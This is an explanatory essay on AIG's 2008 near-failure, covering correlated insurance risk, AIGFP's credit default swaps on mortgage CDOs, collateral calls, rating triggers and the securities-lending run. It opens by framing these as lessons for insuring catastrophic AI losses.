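# AIG's 2008 collapse and the insurance of catastrophic AI risk

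## What was AIG, and what did it sell?

American International Group (AIG) is a New York insurance company that almost went bankrupt in September 2008, at the height of the global financial crisis. It was then the largest insurance organisation in the world. On 16 September, when AIG was a day or less from running out of cash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the total the government eventually made available at $182.3 billion.

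McDonald and Paulson trace AIG's near-failure to two large bets on American real estate. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products (AIGFP), sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on debts. AIG's life insurance companies lent out bonds they owned, took cash as security, and put much of that cash into mortgage investments. This second business, securities lending, is often left out of accounts of the collapse, though its losses were similar in size.

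AIG's collapse is relevant to the newer question of whether private insurers could cover catastrophic losses from artificial intelligence. Like AIG, an insurer that sold such cover would be taking on tail risk, the risk of a rare loss far larger than the usual one.

### How an insurer works

An insurer collects a fee, the premium, from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. Suppose 10,000 households each face a 1% chance per year of a fire that costs $200,000. No household can predict whether it will have a fire, but an insurer of all 10,000 can expect about 100 fires and $20 million of claims. If the fires happen independently, the number will be between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. A premium of $2,000 per household covers the expected claims, and the insurer charges somewhat more to pay its staff and to cover years with unusually high claims.

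All of this depends on the fires being independent. Suppose instead that all 10,000 houses stand on the same fault, and that an earthquake destroys them together once in a hundred years on average. The expected cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $2 billion, a century of premiums, all at once. These houses are correlated risks, meaning they tend to produce losses together because they share a cause. Insurers also use the term accumulation risk, meaning that one event can hit many policies.

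The insurer can limit its losses to make the earthquake survivable. A policy limit caps what it pays on a single contract, so a limit of $150,000 per house reduces the worst case from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. The insurer can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers. For example, it might pay a reinsurer to cover losses between $100 million and $1 billion. The insurer pays the remaining losses first from its reserves (money set aside for claims it expects to pay) and then from its capital (what it owns beyond what it expects to owe). If the capital runs out, some policyholders do not get their money.

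AIG's ordinary property and casualty business worked along these lines, and it did rather well in 2007, according to that year's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies. The division sold cover for $58.8 billion in premiums and kept $47.1 billion, with most of the rest going to reinsurers. Claims used up 65.6% of premiums and expenses another 24.7%, so roughly a tenth remained, before counting $6.1 billion of investment income. The division had done worse in 2005. Catastrophes cost it $2.89 billion, it had to add $1.8 billion to its reserves for older claims, and claims and expenses together came to 104.7% of premiums. It still made an operating profit of $2.3 billion because its investments earned $4.0 billion.

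The business was also spread across many types of insurance and many places. The largest class, workers' compensation, brought in only about 15% of net premiums. Apart from California and New York, no state or foreign country supplied more than 5% of direct premiums.

### AIG at the end of 2007

AIG then had about 116,000 employees and did business in more than 130 countries and jurisdictions. It reported $1.06 trillion of assets and $95.8 billion of shareholders' equity, the accounting figure closest to insurer capital for the whole group. Equity was therefore about 9% of assets, so a 10% fall in the value of the assets, with debts unchanged, would have wiped it out.

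The group reported its business in four segments.

| Segment | What it sold | Assets, end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General Insurance | Property, casualty and commercial insurance; reinsurance; mortgage insurance | $181.7 billion |
| Life Insurance & Retirement Services | Life insurance, annuities, retirement products | $615.4 billion |
| Financial Services | Aircraft leasing, consumer loans, and the derivatives business of AIGFP | $203.9 billion |
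| Asset Management | Investment management, brokerage, private banking | $77.3 billion |

(The segments add up to slightly more than the group total, since amounts that parts of a group owe one another cancel out in the consolidated accounts.)

Insurance accounted for nearly 90% of AIG's net revenue from 2004 to 2006, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to oversee the financial bailouts. AIG described its spread across countries and products as "one of AIG's major strengths", which was a fair description of its insurance business.

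AIG itself was a holding company that owned the operating companies and sold no policies. Each of its American insurers was a separate company with its own capital. Fourteen states and Puerto Rico regulated these insurers, each overseeing the ones legally based there. State regulators want an insurer's money to stay available for its policyholders, so AIG could not freely take its insurers' money when it ran short. In September 2008 it needed New York State's permission for a plan to move $20 billion of assets out of its subsidiaries.

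AIGFP, which AIG created in 1987, operated from Connecticut and London. It was not an insurance company, so state insurance regulators had no authority over it. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the federal agency that supervised AIG had no authority over the swap business either. But AIG guaranteed AIGFP's obligations, so anyone who bought a swap from AIGFP had a claim on AIG.

That guarantee was valuable because of AIG's credit rating. Rating agencies grade companies and debts by how likely they are to pay, and AAA is the top grade. Standard & Poor's, one of the three big agencies, rated AIG AAA from 1983 until 2005. By the Panel's count, only four other financial companies had a AAA from Standard & Poor's in 2005. The rating let AIG borrow cheaply and let AIGFP negotiate easier terms with its customers.

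The AAA rating was also a selling point. Gene Park, a managing director at AIGFP, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported to Congress in 2011, that nobody wants to "buy disaster protection from someone who is not going to be around". AIG lost the rating in spring 2005, after auditors discovered that it had manipulated its earnings. Standard & Poor's lowered AIG to AA, still a strong grade.

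### Mortgage securities, CDOs and swaps

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of property loans. If 1,000 families together pay $2 million a month on their mortgages, an investor who owns a tenth of the security gets about $200,000 a month, and less when families stop paying.

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools other debts, often mortgage-backed securities. Investors buy slices of the pool, called tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. A $100 million pool might have a bottom slice of $10 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $75 million. Losses of $8 million would fall entirely on the bottom slice. Losses of $30 million would wipe out the bottom and middle slices and cost the top one $5 million.

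A multi-sector CDO pools several kinds of debt, such as home loans, commercial property loans and credit card balances. In AIG's case, most of the debt was tied to mortgages. AIGFP generally covered the "super senior" layer, which was the safest on paper because even the AAA slices below it would take losses first.

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract whose seller compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to pay a named debt. Suppose a bank owns a $10 million bond and pays AIGFP $20,000 a year for five years of protection. If the bond defaults and its price drops to $4 million, AIGFP owes the bank the $6 million difference. (Under many contracts, including most of AIGFP's swaps on multi-sector CDOs, the buyer would instead hand over the bond and receive the full $10 million, which has the same financial result.) If the bond never defaults, AIGFP keeps the fees and pays nothing. The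 amount of debt the swap covers, here $10 million, is called its notional amount.

The seller may also have to record a loss when nobody has defaulted, because the contract is marked to market, which means valuing it at today's prices instead of waiting to see how it turns out. Suppose that after a year the bond's issuer has made every payment, but investors have become nervous and the same protection now costs $120,000 a year. AIGFP is committed to providing it for four more years at $20,000 a year, so it has to record a loss of about $400,000, or a little less after discounting.

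Collateral is cash or securities that one party hands over to back up what it may later owe. In the example, the bank might ask AIGFP for $400,000 to cover the swap's fall in value. This demand is known as a collateral call. McDonald and Paulson explain that the bank holds the money against a possible loss and returns it if the loss never comes. How much a seller must hand over, and when, depends on the contract, and AIG's terms varied a lot between customers.

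### How a swap differs from an insurance policy

People often explain swaps by comparing them to insurance. In both, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to pay out if a defined misfortune occurs.

A homeowner can insure only a house whose loss would hurt her, but the buyer of a swap does not need to own the debt or to have lent anyone anything. A hedge fund with no bonds can buy protection on the $10 million bond above, and so can nine other funds. If the bond then becomes worthless, the sellers owe a total of $100 million on $10 million of debt. The total payout on swaps is limited only by how much protection sellers choose to sell, rather than by the value of what is insured, as it is with houses. If the contract requires delivery, a buyer without the bond may have to get one, as the Congressional Oversight Panel notes, but this is only an inconvenience.

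Sellers of swaps also faced different rules from sellers of insurance. An insurance company must set aside a reserve against losses when it sells a policy. The law did not treat swaps as insurance contracts, so this rule did not apply to them, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIGFP made no provision for a fall in the value of what it had covered. AIGFP's models estimated almost no chance of a real loss on the safest slices, but an insurance regulator would not have had to accept that estimate.

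The most important difference turned out to be timing. A fire insurer pays after a fire. Insurance rules likewise forbade companies that specialised in guaranteeing bonds, such as MBIA and Ambac, to pay out before actual losses occurred. AIGFP sold comparable protection but agreed to hand over collateral if the covered securities fell in price or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. It could therefore owe billions while every covered security was still paying on schedule. In fact, AIGFP's first loss from a missed payment on these securities, $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008, after the rescue.

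### Timeline, 2003 to 2008

- 2003: AIGFP began selling swaps on multi-sector CDOs, by McDonald and Paulson's dating. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which relied on a briefing from AIG's lawyers, puts the first one in 2004.
- Spring 2005: AIG's board forced out Maurice "Hank" Greenberg, chief executive since 1968, and Standard & Poor's cut the company's rating from AAA to AA.
- December 2005: AIGFP decided to stop selling new swaps on CDOs that contained subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). A handful of deals already under way closed in early 2006.
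- 26 July 2007: Andrew Davilman of Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, emailed Alan Frost, an AIGFP executive who was on holiday. Nagel (2015) opens a business school case with the message, which marks the start of AIG's first collateral dispute.
- 9 August 2007: AIG told investors publicly for the first time, on a call about its quarterly results, that it had sold swaps on multi-sector CDOs.
- 28 February 2008: AIG (2008) reported net income of $6.20 billion for 2007, down from $14.05 billion the year before.
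- 6 August 2008: AIG announced large losses for the second quarter.
- 15 September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. In the late afternoon Standard & Poor's cut AIG's rating by three notches, and the other two big agencies, Moody's and Fitch, cut it by two.
- 16 September 2008: The Federal Reserve Board authorised the $85 billion loan. AIG's directors met at 5 p.m. to consider the terms, and at 8 p.m. the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, telephoned the New York Fed to accept.

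## How did AIG come to hold one concentrated risk?

AIGFP sold its swaps on multi-sector CDOs in more than a hundred separate deals and judged each of them nearly riskless. But the deals all turned out to depend on the American housing market, so a fall in that market could cause losses on many of them at once, just as one earthquake can damage many insured houses.

### Why a shared cause defeats pooling

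The variance of a loss, σ², measures how unpredictable the loss is by averaging its squared distance from the expected value. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly how far a loss typically falls from its expected value. The correlation between two risks, ρ, measures how closely they move together, and is 0 for unrelated risks and 1 for risks that always occur together.

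Suppose an insurer holds n policies, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the total loss is the sum of n terms of σ², one per policy, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one for each policy paired with each other policy. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and the insurer can make it as small as it likes by selling more policies. If ρ is above 0, selling more policies shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

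An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, expects 10 claims a year. If the policies are independent, it will have fewer than 20 claims in about 997 years out of 1,000, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If instead a single cause, with a 1% chance per year, triggers all 1,000 claims together, the expected number is still 10, but the insurer has to be able to pay $1 billion, and $20 million would cover only 2% of that.

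The second insurer will probably have the better track record, too. Over ten years the first one pays about 100 claims, while the second has a 90% chance of paying none. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that this kind of business is safe.

Correlations are rarely that extreme, but even small ones greatly increase an insurer's risk. Suppose that each policy has a 0.5% chance of a claim in 19 years out of 20, and a 10.5% chance in the twentieth, a recession year. The average is still 1%, and the correlation between any two policies is only about 0.05. Yet an insurer with 1,000 policies should expect 105 claims in the recession year. Selling more policies barely reduces the risk, because the standard deviation of the share of policies with a claim is about 2.2 percentage points with either 1,000 or 10,000 policies.

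### The $527 billion of swaps

At the end of 2007 AIGFP's credit default swaps covered $527 billion of debt, which McDonald and Paulson divide as follows.

| What the swaps covered | Notional amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion | 44% |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion | 28% |
| Corporate debt and pooled corporate loans | $70 billion | 13% |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | 15% |

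The swaps on multi-sector CDOs, in the last row, caused nearly all the loss. They accounted for 98% of the $11.5 billion that AIG lost on its swaps in 2007, as McDonald and Paulson report. In 2008 they accounted for about nine-tenths, or $25.7 billion of roughly $28 billion. The 2008 figure comes from AIG's annual report, as cited in *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which takes the side of AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg.

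The swaps in the first two rows, which covered $379 billion in all, were a different business. AIGFP sold them mainly to European banks, whose regulators let them hold less capital against loans once AIGFP had taken on the risk. AIG lost $379 million on these swaps in 2008, or 0.1% of the amount covered.

Most of AIGFP's experience was with this calmer kind of swap. It started selling credit default swaps in 1998, according to *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report by the official watchdog of the US bailout programme, and at the end of 2004 most of its exposure was still to corporate debt. Its years of good results before it expanded into mortgages therefore came mostly from a different risk.

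The multi-sector portfolio consisted of about 117 trades, according to *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Forster, 2010). Forster had run AIGFP's asset desk since 2003. CDOs that contained subprime mortgages made up $57.8 billion of the $80.3 billion outstanding in mid-2008. The *Fact Sheet* also quotes a claim from Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* that the loans behind AIGFP's swaps went from 2% subprime to 95%. This cannot be right for the whole portfolio, since more than a quarter of it by value contained no subprime loans, but it may be right for some of the later deals.

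### Why the safest slices fail together

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the appeal of CDO slices with an example of two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of default and pays $1, or nothing if it defaults. A bank pools them and sells two $1 slices. The bottom slice loses its money if either bond defaults, and the top slice only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has a 1% chance of loss, which makes it far safer than either bond. If the bonds always default together, its chance of loss is 10%, so it is no safer than either bond.

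The safety of the top slice therefore depends on how accurately correlation is estimated. For mortgages, that estimate was badly wrong. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how bankers and rating agencies expected good loans in one region to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

Pooling also makes the top slices of different pools much more alike than the loans inside them are. This effect is less obvious, but it matters more for AIG.

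A bank might have loans that, like the risks described earlier, each have a 0.5% chance of failing in an ordinary year and a 10.5% chance in a recession year. It puts 1,000 of them into each of 117 pools, and the top slice of a pool loses money only if more than 5% of the pool's loans fail. In an ordinary year, about 5 loans in each pool fail, and no top slice comes close to a loss. In a recession year, about 105 fail, and every top slice takes a loss. Two top slices therefore have a correlation of almost 1, even though two individual loans have a correlation of only 0.05. Pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers but not the bad luck they share. The lower slices absorb the losses of ordinary years, so only a recession can cause losses in the top slices.

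An insurer of 117 such slices is barely diversified. If AIGFP's trades had been independent and of equal size, the standard deviation of its average loss per trade would have been about an eleventh of a single trade's. With a correlation of 0.9 between trades, it would have been 95% of a single trade's.

*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) takes its title from this property. Investors in an ordinary catastrophe bond lose their money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. Hurricanes have little effect on the rest of an investor's wealth, so a modest yield attracts buyers. Investors in the top slice of a CDO lose money in a severe slump, when most of their other assets are also falling, so they should demand a much higher yield. The paper finds that many of these securities offered far lower yields than other investments with a similar pattern of losses. Credit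 ratings do not reveal the problem, because they measure how likely a default is (or how much investors should expect to lose), not whether the losses would come when other assets are falling too.

Mortgage CDOs had a further weakness. They mostly held slices of mortgage-backed securities, so the slicing had happened twice. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years. The top slice of each pool, which bore only losses beyond 12%, qualified for a AAA rating. Doubling the chance of default to 10% cut the top slice's expected payoff by just 0.01%. They then built a second CDO out of the pools' middle slices, which bore losses between 6% and 12%. The middle slice of this new CDO also qualified for AAA, but doubling the chance of default halved its expected payoff, and the new CDO's top slice lost a substantial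 part of its value.

AIGFP insured, for example, Adirondack 2005-1, a CDO that Goldman Sachs created in 2005 with $1.52 billion of slices. AIGFP covered the top $1.34 billion, so the lower slices could absorb losses of about 12% before AIGFP owed anything, the same cushion as in the simulation's first round. But almost 79% of the money was to go into residential mortgage-backed securities, so the simulation's second round is the better comparison.

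### Why AIG thought the risk was negligible

AIGFP analysed its deals with a model built by Gary Gorton, an academic economist who consulted for it. Forster's testimony describes how AIGFP used the model. The team first obtained a list of the bonds in the CDO, with their ratings from the three big agencies. It lowered some of the ratings and assumed that bondholders would recover unusually little from defaulted bonds. The model then applied default rates from a recession worse than any since the Second World War. AIGFP used the results to work out how much loss the lower slices would have to absorb for its own layer to be safe, then added a further cushion.

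According to an earlier version of McDonald and Paulson's paper, AIGFP had a strict standard. Modelling had to show with 99.85% confidence that the layer AIGFP insured would suffer no loss, in a scenario centred on the worst post-war recession. Forster told investors in May 2007 that the business always assumed the worst recession he could imagine, a remark later quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Joe Cassano, In His Own Words*.

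The trouble started with the ratings. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so the rating agencies had little history to go on. According to Coval and colleagues, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors discovered in March 2007 that Fitch's model assumed constantly rising house prices. Lowering some ratings protects against mistakes about particular bonds, but much less against a mistake that affects all of them.

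The standard also applied to one deal at a time, so the risk to a portfolio of 117 deals depended on how they were related. If each deal had a 0.15% chance of loss in such a recession and the deals were independent, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one lost money, and almost no chance that many did. If they shared a single cause of loss, there would be a 0.15% chance that all 117 lost money together. An insurer can easily absorb a loss on one or two deals, but losses on all of them could ruin it.

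AIG's approval rules had the same gap. In *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Cassano (2010), who became head of AIGFP in 2002, said that AIG's Credit Risk Committee had to approve every swap above $250 million. A swap above $5 billion also needed approval from AIG's chief executive or chief risk officer. But the average multi-sector trade was under $700 million, so AIGFP could build up a $78 billion position without proposing a single deal that needed either executive's approval. An insurance underwriter would call this a failure to control accumulation risk.

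The committee did have information about the whole portfolio. Forster testified that its approval memos typically included a table of the existing swaps by asset type, including mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission still concluded that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the mortgage exposure.

On AIG's August 2007 earnings call, Cassano said it was hard to "see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG lost a dollar on the swaps. Berkelmans, an economist formerly at the Lowy Institute, suggests that no quotation better captures the hubris before the crisis. On the same call, AIG's head of risk management, Bob Lewis, said that investments rated AAA or AA would be impaired only if house prices fell as far as in a depression and defaults reached levels never seen before. So AIG had identified the event that could hit its whole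 portfolio, but considered it too unlikely to worry about.

In December Cassano estimated that the swaps had lost $1.5 billion in value. One of the calculations behind this figure included a $3.6 billion adjustment in AIG's favour, according to *AIG Statement Summary* (2010). AIG's auditors later rejected the adjustment for lack of evidence, a decision Cassano still disputed in 2010.

In his defence, Cassano told the inquiry that he had always been talking about realised losses, meaning money AIG would have to pay because borrowers defaulted. He said the loans were diversified and there was always a AAA layer below AIGFP's own. He thought there would have been few, if any, realised losses if the government's rescue had not ended the contracts early. McDonald and Paulson later found that many of the insured securities did suffer losses. Cassano also pointed out that AIGFP's best-paid employees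 had to leave up to 45% of their pay in the business for several years, and could lose it if the business did badly.

The pay rules suggest that AIGFP's staff believed in what they were selling, which fits McDonald and Paulson's reading of the evidence. But Cassano's argument relied too heavily on the CDOs being diversified. A CDO can hold mortgages from thirty states, along with some car loans and commercial property, and still do badly whenever American housing does.

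### The decision to stop, and the exposure that remained

AIGFP started to have doubts in July 2005, when Forster asked whether its model needed to account better for interest-only loans, borrowers with low credit scores and deals concentrated in particular regions. His main worry, which others came to share, was that lenders were lowering their standards for new mortgages. After several months of discussion, AIGFP decided to stop covering CDOs with subprime loans and announced this in February 2006. Cassano told the inquiry that some competitors were expanding at the time.

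AIG had already sold a great deal of protection by then. Greenberg has argued that it should have cut back when it lost its AAA rating in spring 2005. Cassano and Forster played down the growth in 2005. Forster attributed it to a growing market, and Cassano noted that the portfolio had grown faster in percentage terms in earlier years, though that is common when a portfolio starts small. McDonald and Paulson's figures support Greenberg on the timing, since AIG issued more than half of its swaps after the 2005 downgrades. He is hardly a neutral witness, though, and AIGFP entered the multi-sector business while he was still in charge.

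The decision to stop applied only to new business. AIGFP considered hedging the existing swaps by paying someone else to take on part of the risk, but chose not to. Cassano said the older deals predated the decline in lending standards. Forster told the inquiry that hedging would have been prudent with hindsight, but that it would have contradicted the analysis the whole business was based on. If a model puts the risk near zero, paying anything to remove it looks like too much. The *Fact Sheet* argues that AIGFP could have used the ABX indices, which tracked subprime mortgage securities and came into use from 2006. It is unclear how much of a $78 billion position it could have hedged in such a new market. AIG's ordinary insurers bought reinsurance, but AIGFP kept nearly all of its mortgage risk.

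Cassano's argument about the older deals had two flaws. The loans of 2004 and 2005 were on houses in the same market as those of 2006, so a fall in house prices would hurt both. The managers of some older deals could also replace mortgages that borrowers had paid off or defaulted on, and McDonald and Paulson report that the replacements included loans from 2006 and 2007, which were especially likely to default. Some of the loans behind AIGFP's commitments therefore got worse, even though the total amount it covered hardly changed, going from $80 billion in December 2005 to $78 billion two years later.

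AIG's securities lending business sped up its purchases of mortgage securities after 2005, just as AIGFP was pulling back. The business had less than $30 billion of bonds out on loan at the end of 2003 and $88.4 billion at its peak in the third quarter of 2007. By the end of 2007, 65% of the cash it had taken in was in securities exposed to house prices and loan defaults. Forster's concern about new mortgages applied to these purchases as much as to the swaps.

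Investors could see little of this. AIG's annual report for 2006 disclosed $483.6 billion of credit default swaps but did not break them down. McDonald and Paulson found that "multi-sector" does not appear in that report and "CDO" appears twice. In the 2007 report, the terms appear 23 and 93 times, respectively.

### How the swaps raised AIG's leverage

The swaps also made AIG more indebted than its balance sheet suggested. Selling a swap on a bond has the same economic effect as borrowing money to buy the bond. Either way, the firm earns a margin as long as the bond pays, and takes the loss if the bond defaults. McDonald and Paulson give the example of a firm with $100 of assets, $90 of debt and $10 of equity. If it sells a swap on $50 of mortgage securities, it is in the position of a firm with $150 of assets and $140 of debt. Its equity is still $10, so its leverage, the ratio of assets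 to equity, rises from 10:1 to 15:1.

At the end of 2007, AIG's reported assets were 11.1 times its equity, so a 9% fall in their value would have wiped out the equity. Including the $527 billion of swaps raises the ratio to 16.6, at which a 6% fall would have been enough. McDonald and Paulson put AIG's total exposure to real estate, including the investments made through securities lending, at $380 billion, almost four times its equity.

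This adjustment is crude, as they acknowledge, because it ignores differences in asset quality. Most of the $527 billion was in swaps that lost very little. Adding only the $78 billion on multi-sector CDOs raises the ratio from 11.1 to just 11.9, which would not have alarmed anyone. But that $78 billion equaled about four-fifths of AIG's equity, and those swaps could all lose value at the same time.

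## How did falling prices become a demand for cash that AIG could not meet?

A company can carry paper losses for years if nobody can demand cash from it, but AIG's contracts let two groups do so. Buyers of AIGFP's swaps could demand collateral when the insured CDOs fell in price, and the banks that had borrowed AIG's bonds could return them and take back their cash. On 15 September 2008 alone, the swap buyers' demands rose by $8.6 billion and AIG repaid the banks $5.2 billion.

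### What the swap contracts required

Suppose a bank owns a $1 billion slice of a CDO and has bought protection on it from AIGFP. The contract requires AIGFP to hand over collateral only for any loss in value beyond a 4% threshold. If the slice falls from 100 cents on the dollar to 90, it has lost $100 million. The first $40 million is within the threshold, so AIGFP owes the bank $60 million in cash collateral.

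Suppose the threshold applies only while AIG keeps its AA rating, and a rating agency cuts AIG to A. The other $40 million is then due at once, even though the slice has not fallen any further in value.

McDonald and Paulson point out that the uncollected $40 million amounts to a loan from the bank to AIG. A clause like this one, called a rating trigger, makes AIG repay the loan when its credit gets worse, which is when it will find it hardest to borrow elsewhere.

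AIGFP's real terms varied widely. Some contracts required no collateral at all. McDonald and Paulson give three examples from December 2007.

| Bank | Swaps | Amount covered | Fall in value before AIGFP owed collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 44 | $17.09 billion | 4%, while AIGFP's rating stayed in the AA range |
| Société Générale | 38 | $18.64 billion | 8%, while AIGFP and the insured security both kept AA ratings; less after a downgrade of either |
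| Royal Bank of Scotland | 4 | $1.35 billion | None |

These terms helped AIGFP win business. Dinallo (2010), in *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, quoted a 2009 Financial Times article by Henny Sender, which put AIG's booming sales of protection down to the generous collateral it offered. The specialist bond insurers, Sender wrote, had balked at such terms. (Eric Dinallo was New York's insurance superintendent from January 2007 to July 2009.)

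The Congressional Oversight Panel lists three things that determined how much collateral AIG had to post: the market value of the insured CDO, the CDO's credit rating and AIG's own credit rating. A fall in house prices could worsen all three, since AIG's rating depended partly on its losses on the CDOs.

### A dispute with no market price to settle it

Goldman Sachs made the first collateral call, for $1.8 billion, on 27 July 2007. Less than a week later, it reduced the demand to $1.2 billion. AIGFP disputed both figures, according to *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce, 2014).

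A $600 million change within a week shows how uncertain the prices were. The CDO slices rarely traded, so nobody could look up what they were worth. AIGFP was badly placed to dispute the prices because it had no model of its own for valuing the slices. The model it had used to approve the deals estimated whether the slices would eventually suffer losses, but the contracts based collateral on what a buyer would pay for them at the time.

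The Panel calls the dispute that followed a "battle of the models". AIG argued that a lack of trading had temporarily distorted prices, and for a while it settled disputes one at a time, often with partial payments. But it could not hold out indefinitely, because other lenders it depended on would take a refusal to post collateral as a sign that it was unable to.

Peirce reports that AIG's senior executives did not know that the collateral depended on the value of the insured securities. Cassano said AIGFP kept a pool of liquid securities for collateral calls, but the pool proved too small, and AIGFP had to ask its parent for cash. The parent began to model the whole group's cash needs under stress only in the second half of 2007. Until then, each AIG business had managed its own cash.

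### The downgrade

By the end of June 2008, AIG had handed over $13.2 billion in collateral on the multi-sector swaps. McDonald and Paulson trace what happened next, using a record of the collateral calls that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
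| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

Demands for cash grew by $7.7 billion over the eleven weeks to Friday 12 September, and by another $8.6 billion over the next three days. On the last of those days, Monday 15 September, the three rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating to the A range.

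The downgrade was partly a result of earlier collateral calls. Falling CDO prices forced AIG to report losses and post cash. AIG lost $13.2 billion in the first half of 2008, and the rating agencies had already lowered its rating in May. It raised $20 billion of new capital that month, but this did not satisfy the agencies. Each further downgrade would increase the collateral calls and weaken AIG again. In August, Goldman's analysts warned investors that AIG might need more capital or lose its rating.

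Exactly how much of the $8.6 billion came from rating triggers is unclear. Société Générale's demand rose by about $5.5 billion, from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion. McDonald and Paulson attribute the jump to the downgrade, and the timing supports them, but removing an 8% threshold, as in the example, on $18.64 billion of swaps could account for at most $1.5 billion of it. The rest must have come from lower valuations, other clauses or calls the bank had previously held back.

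AIGFP had also sold swaps covering $379 billion to help European banks reduce their capital requirements. This was nearly five times as much as the multi-sector swaps covered, but AIG had posted less than $500 million of collateral on the European banks' swaps by mid-September. The Panel suggests that the insured loans had held their value better and that the contracts differed.

### Securities lending as borrowing

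Insurers normally use securities lending to earn a little extra on bonds they plan to keep. The insurer lends a bond to a bank and receives cash worth about 102% of the bond's value. It invests the cash, pays the bank part of the return (the "rebate") and keeps the rest. When the bank returns the bond, the insurer must return the cash. Most insurers therefore keep much of the cash in investments they can sell quickly.

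AIG lent bonds mainly to raise money. One AIG employee explained that the banks borrowing them wanted a good return on their cash from a strong company for a month at a time. For the most part, they were not looking for scarce bonds. A non-insurance AIG subsidiary collected bonds from the life insurance companies, lent them out, invested the cash and split the profit equally with the insurers.

The programme was large and unusually risky. AIG lent 19% of its American life insurers' assets in 2007, while MetLife, another active lender, never lent more than 10%. AIG had invested 65% of the cash in securities tied to housing and other consumer credit, compared with an average of 33% in an industry survey. It kept only 16% in cash and short-term investments, compared with an average of 25%. Nearly all of its loans lasted one month, but the mortgage securities it bought would take years to pay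 off.

AIG had allowed this deliberately. Peirce reports that the company raised the ceiling on asset-backed securities from 50% of the invested cash in 1999 to 75% in December 2005, the same month AIGFP decided to stop insuring subprime CDOs. AIG's risk managers had told the investment department they were worried about mortgage lending. As a compromise, the department could keep buying up to a limit, but only the highest-rated securities. Kevin McGinn, AIG's chief credit officer, later compared the result to Nero fiddling while Rome burned.

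### How the run worked

Suppose an insurer lends $100 million of bonds, takes $102 million of cash and invests it in the same proportions as AIG. It then holds about $16 million in cash, $19 million in corporate bonds and $66 million in mortgage and consumer-credit securities. As long as banks keep renewing their loans, it doesn't have to sell any of these investments.

Then half of the banks ask for their money, $51 million in all. The insurer's cash and the sale of its corporate bonds cover about $36 million, so it still needs $15 million. If its remaining securities now sell for 60 cents on the dollar, it has to sell securities that originally cost $25 million, at a $10 million loss. It still owes the other half of the banks $51 million, and its remaining investments would sell for only about $24 million.

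(The 60 cents is realistic. At the end of September 2008, AIG's lending programme held about $40 billion of mortgage securities with a market value of around $23.5 billion, by the Panel's account.)

The banks still holding AIG's bonds could keep them if AIG failed, and the main loss would fall on the life insurers. But a bank that stayed risked a dispute over who owned what, which it could avoid by returning the bonds and taking back its cash. McDonald and Paulson compare the banks to depositors without deposit insurance, who have good reason to withdraw their money early.

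AIG saw the danger in August 2007, a year before the run. Mark Hutchings, who ran the lending business, later said he had never heard the word "subprime" before he went on holiday that summer. When he returned, senior managers were asking how much subprime debt AIG owned. AIG stopped putting new cash into long-term investments and sold those it could at little or no loss. It also lent out more bonds so that it could use new borrowers' cash to repay those who left. Peirce reports that this extra lending took the programme to $94 billion in October 2007, above the $88.4 billion peak that McDonald and Paulson give.

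That gave AIG more time, but on worsening terms. It eventually paid banks more for their cash than it earned by investing it. It also accepted less cash for each bond, first 100% of the bond's value, then 98% and 95%. By September 2008, Barclays was providing only 73% and Credit Suisse 80%. To raise $1 billion, AIG had to lend $980 million of bonds at 102%, but $1.37 billion at 73%.

State rules required the life insurers to hold 102% collateral, so the parent company made up the difference. It also promised to cover the insurers' losses when the programme sold securities, up to $500 million at first and eventually up to $5 billion. By the end of August 2008 it had put in $3.3 billion. The parent was also supplying the cash for AIGFP's collateral calls, so the programme and AIGFP now depended on the same source of cash.

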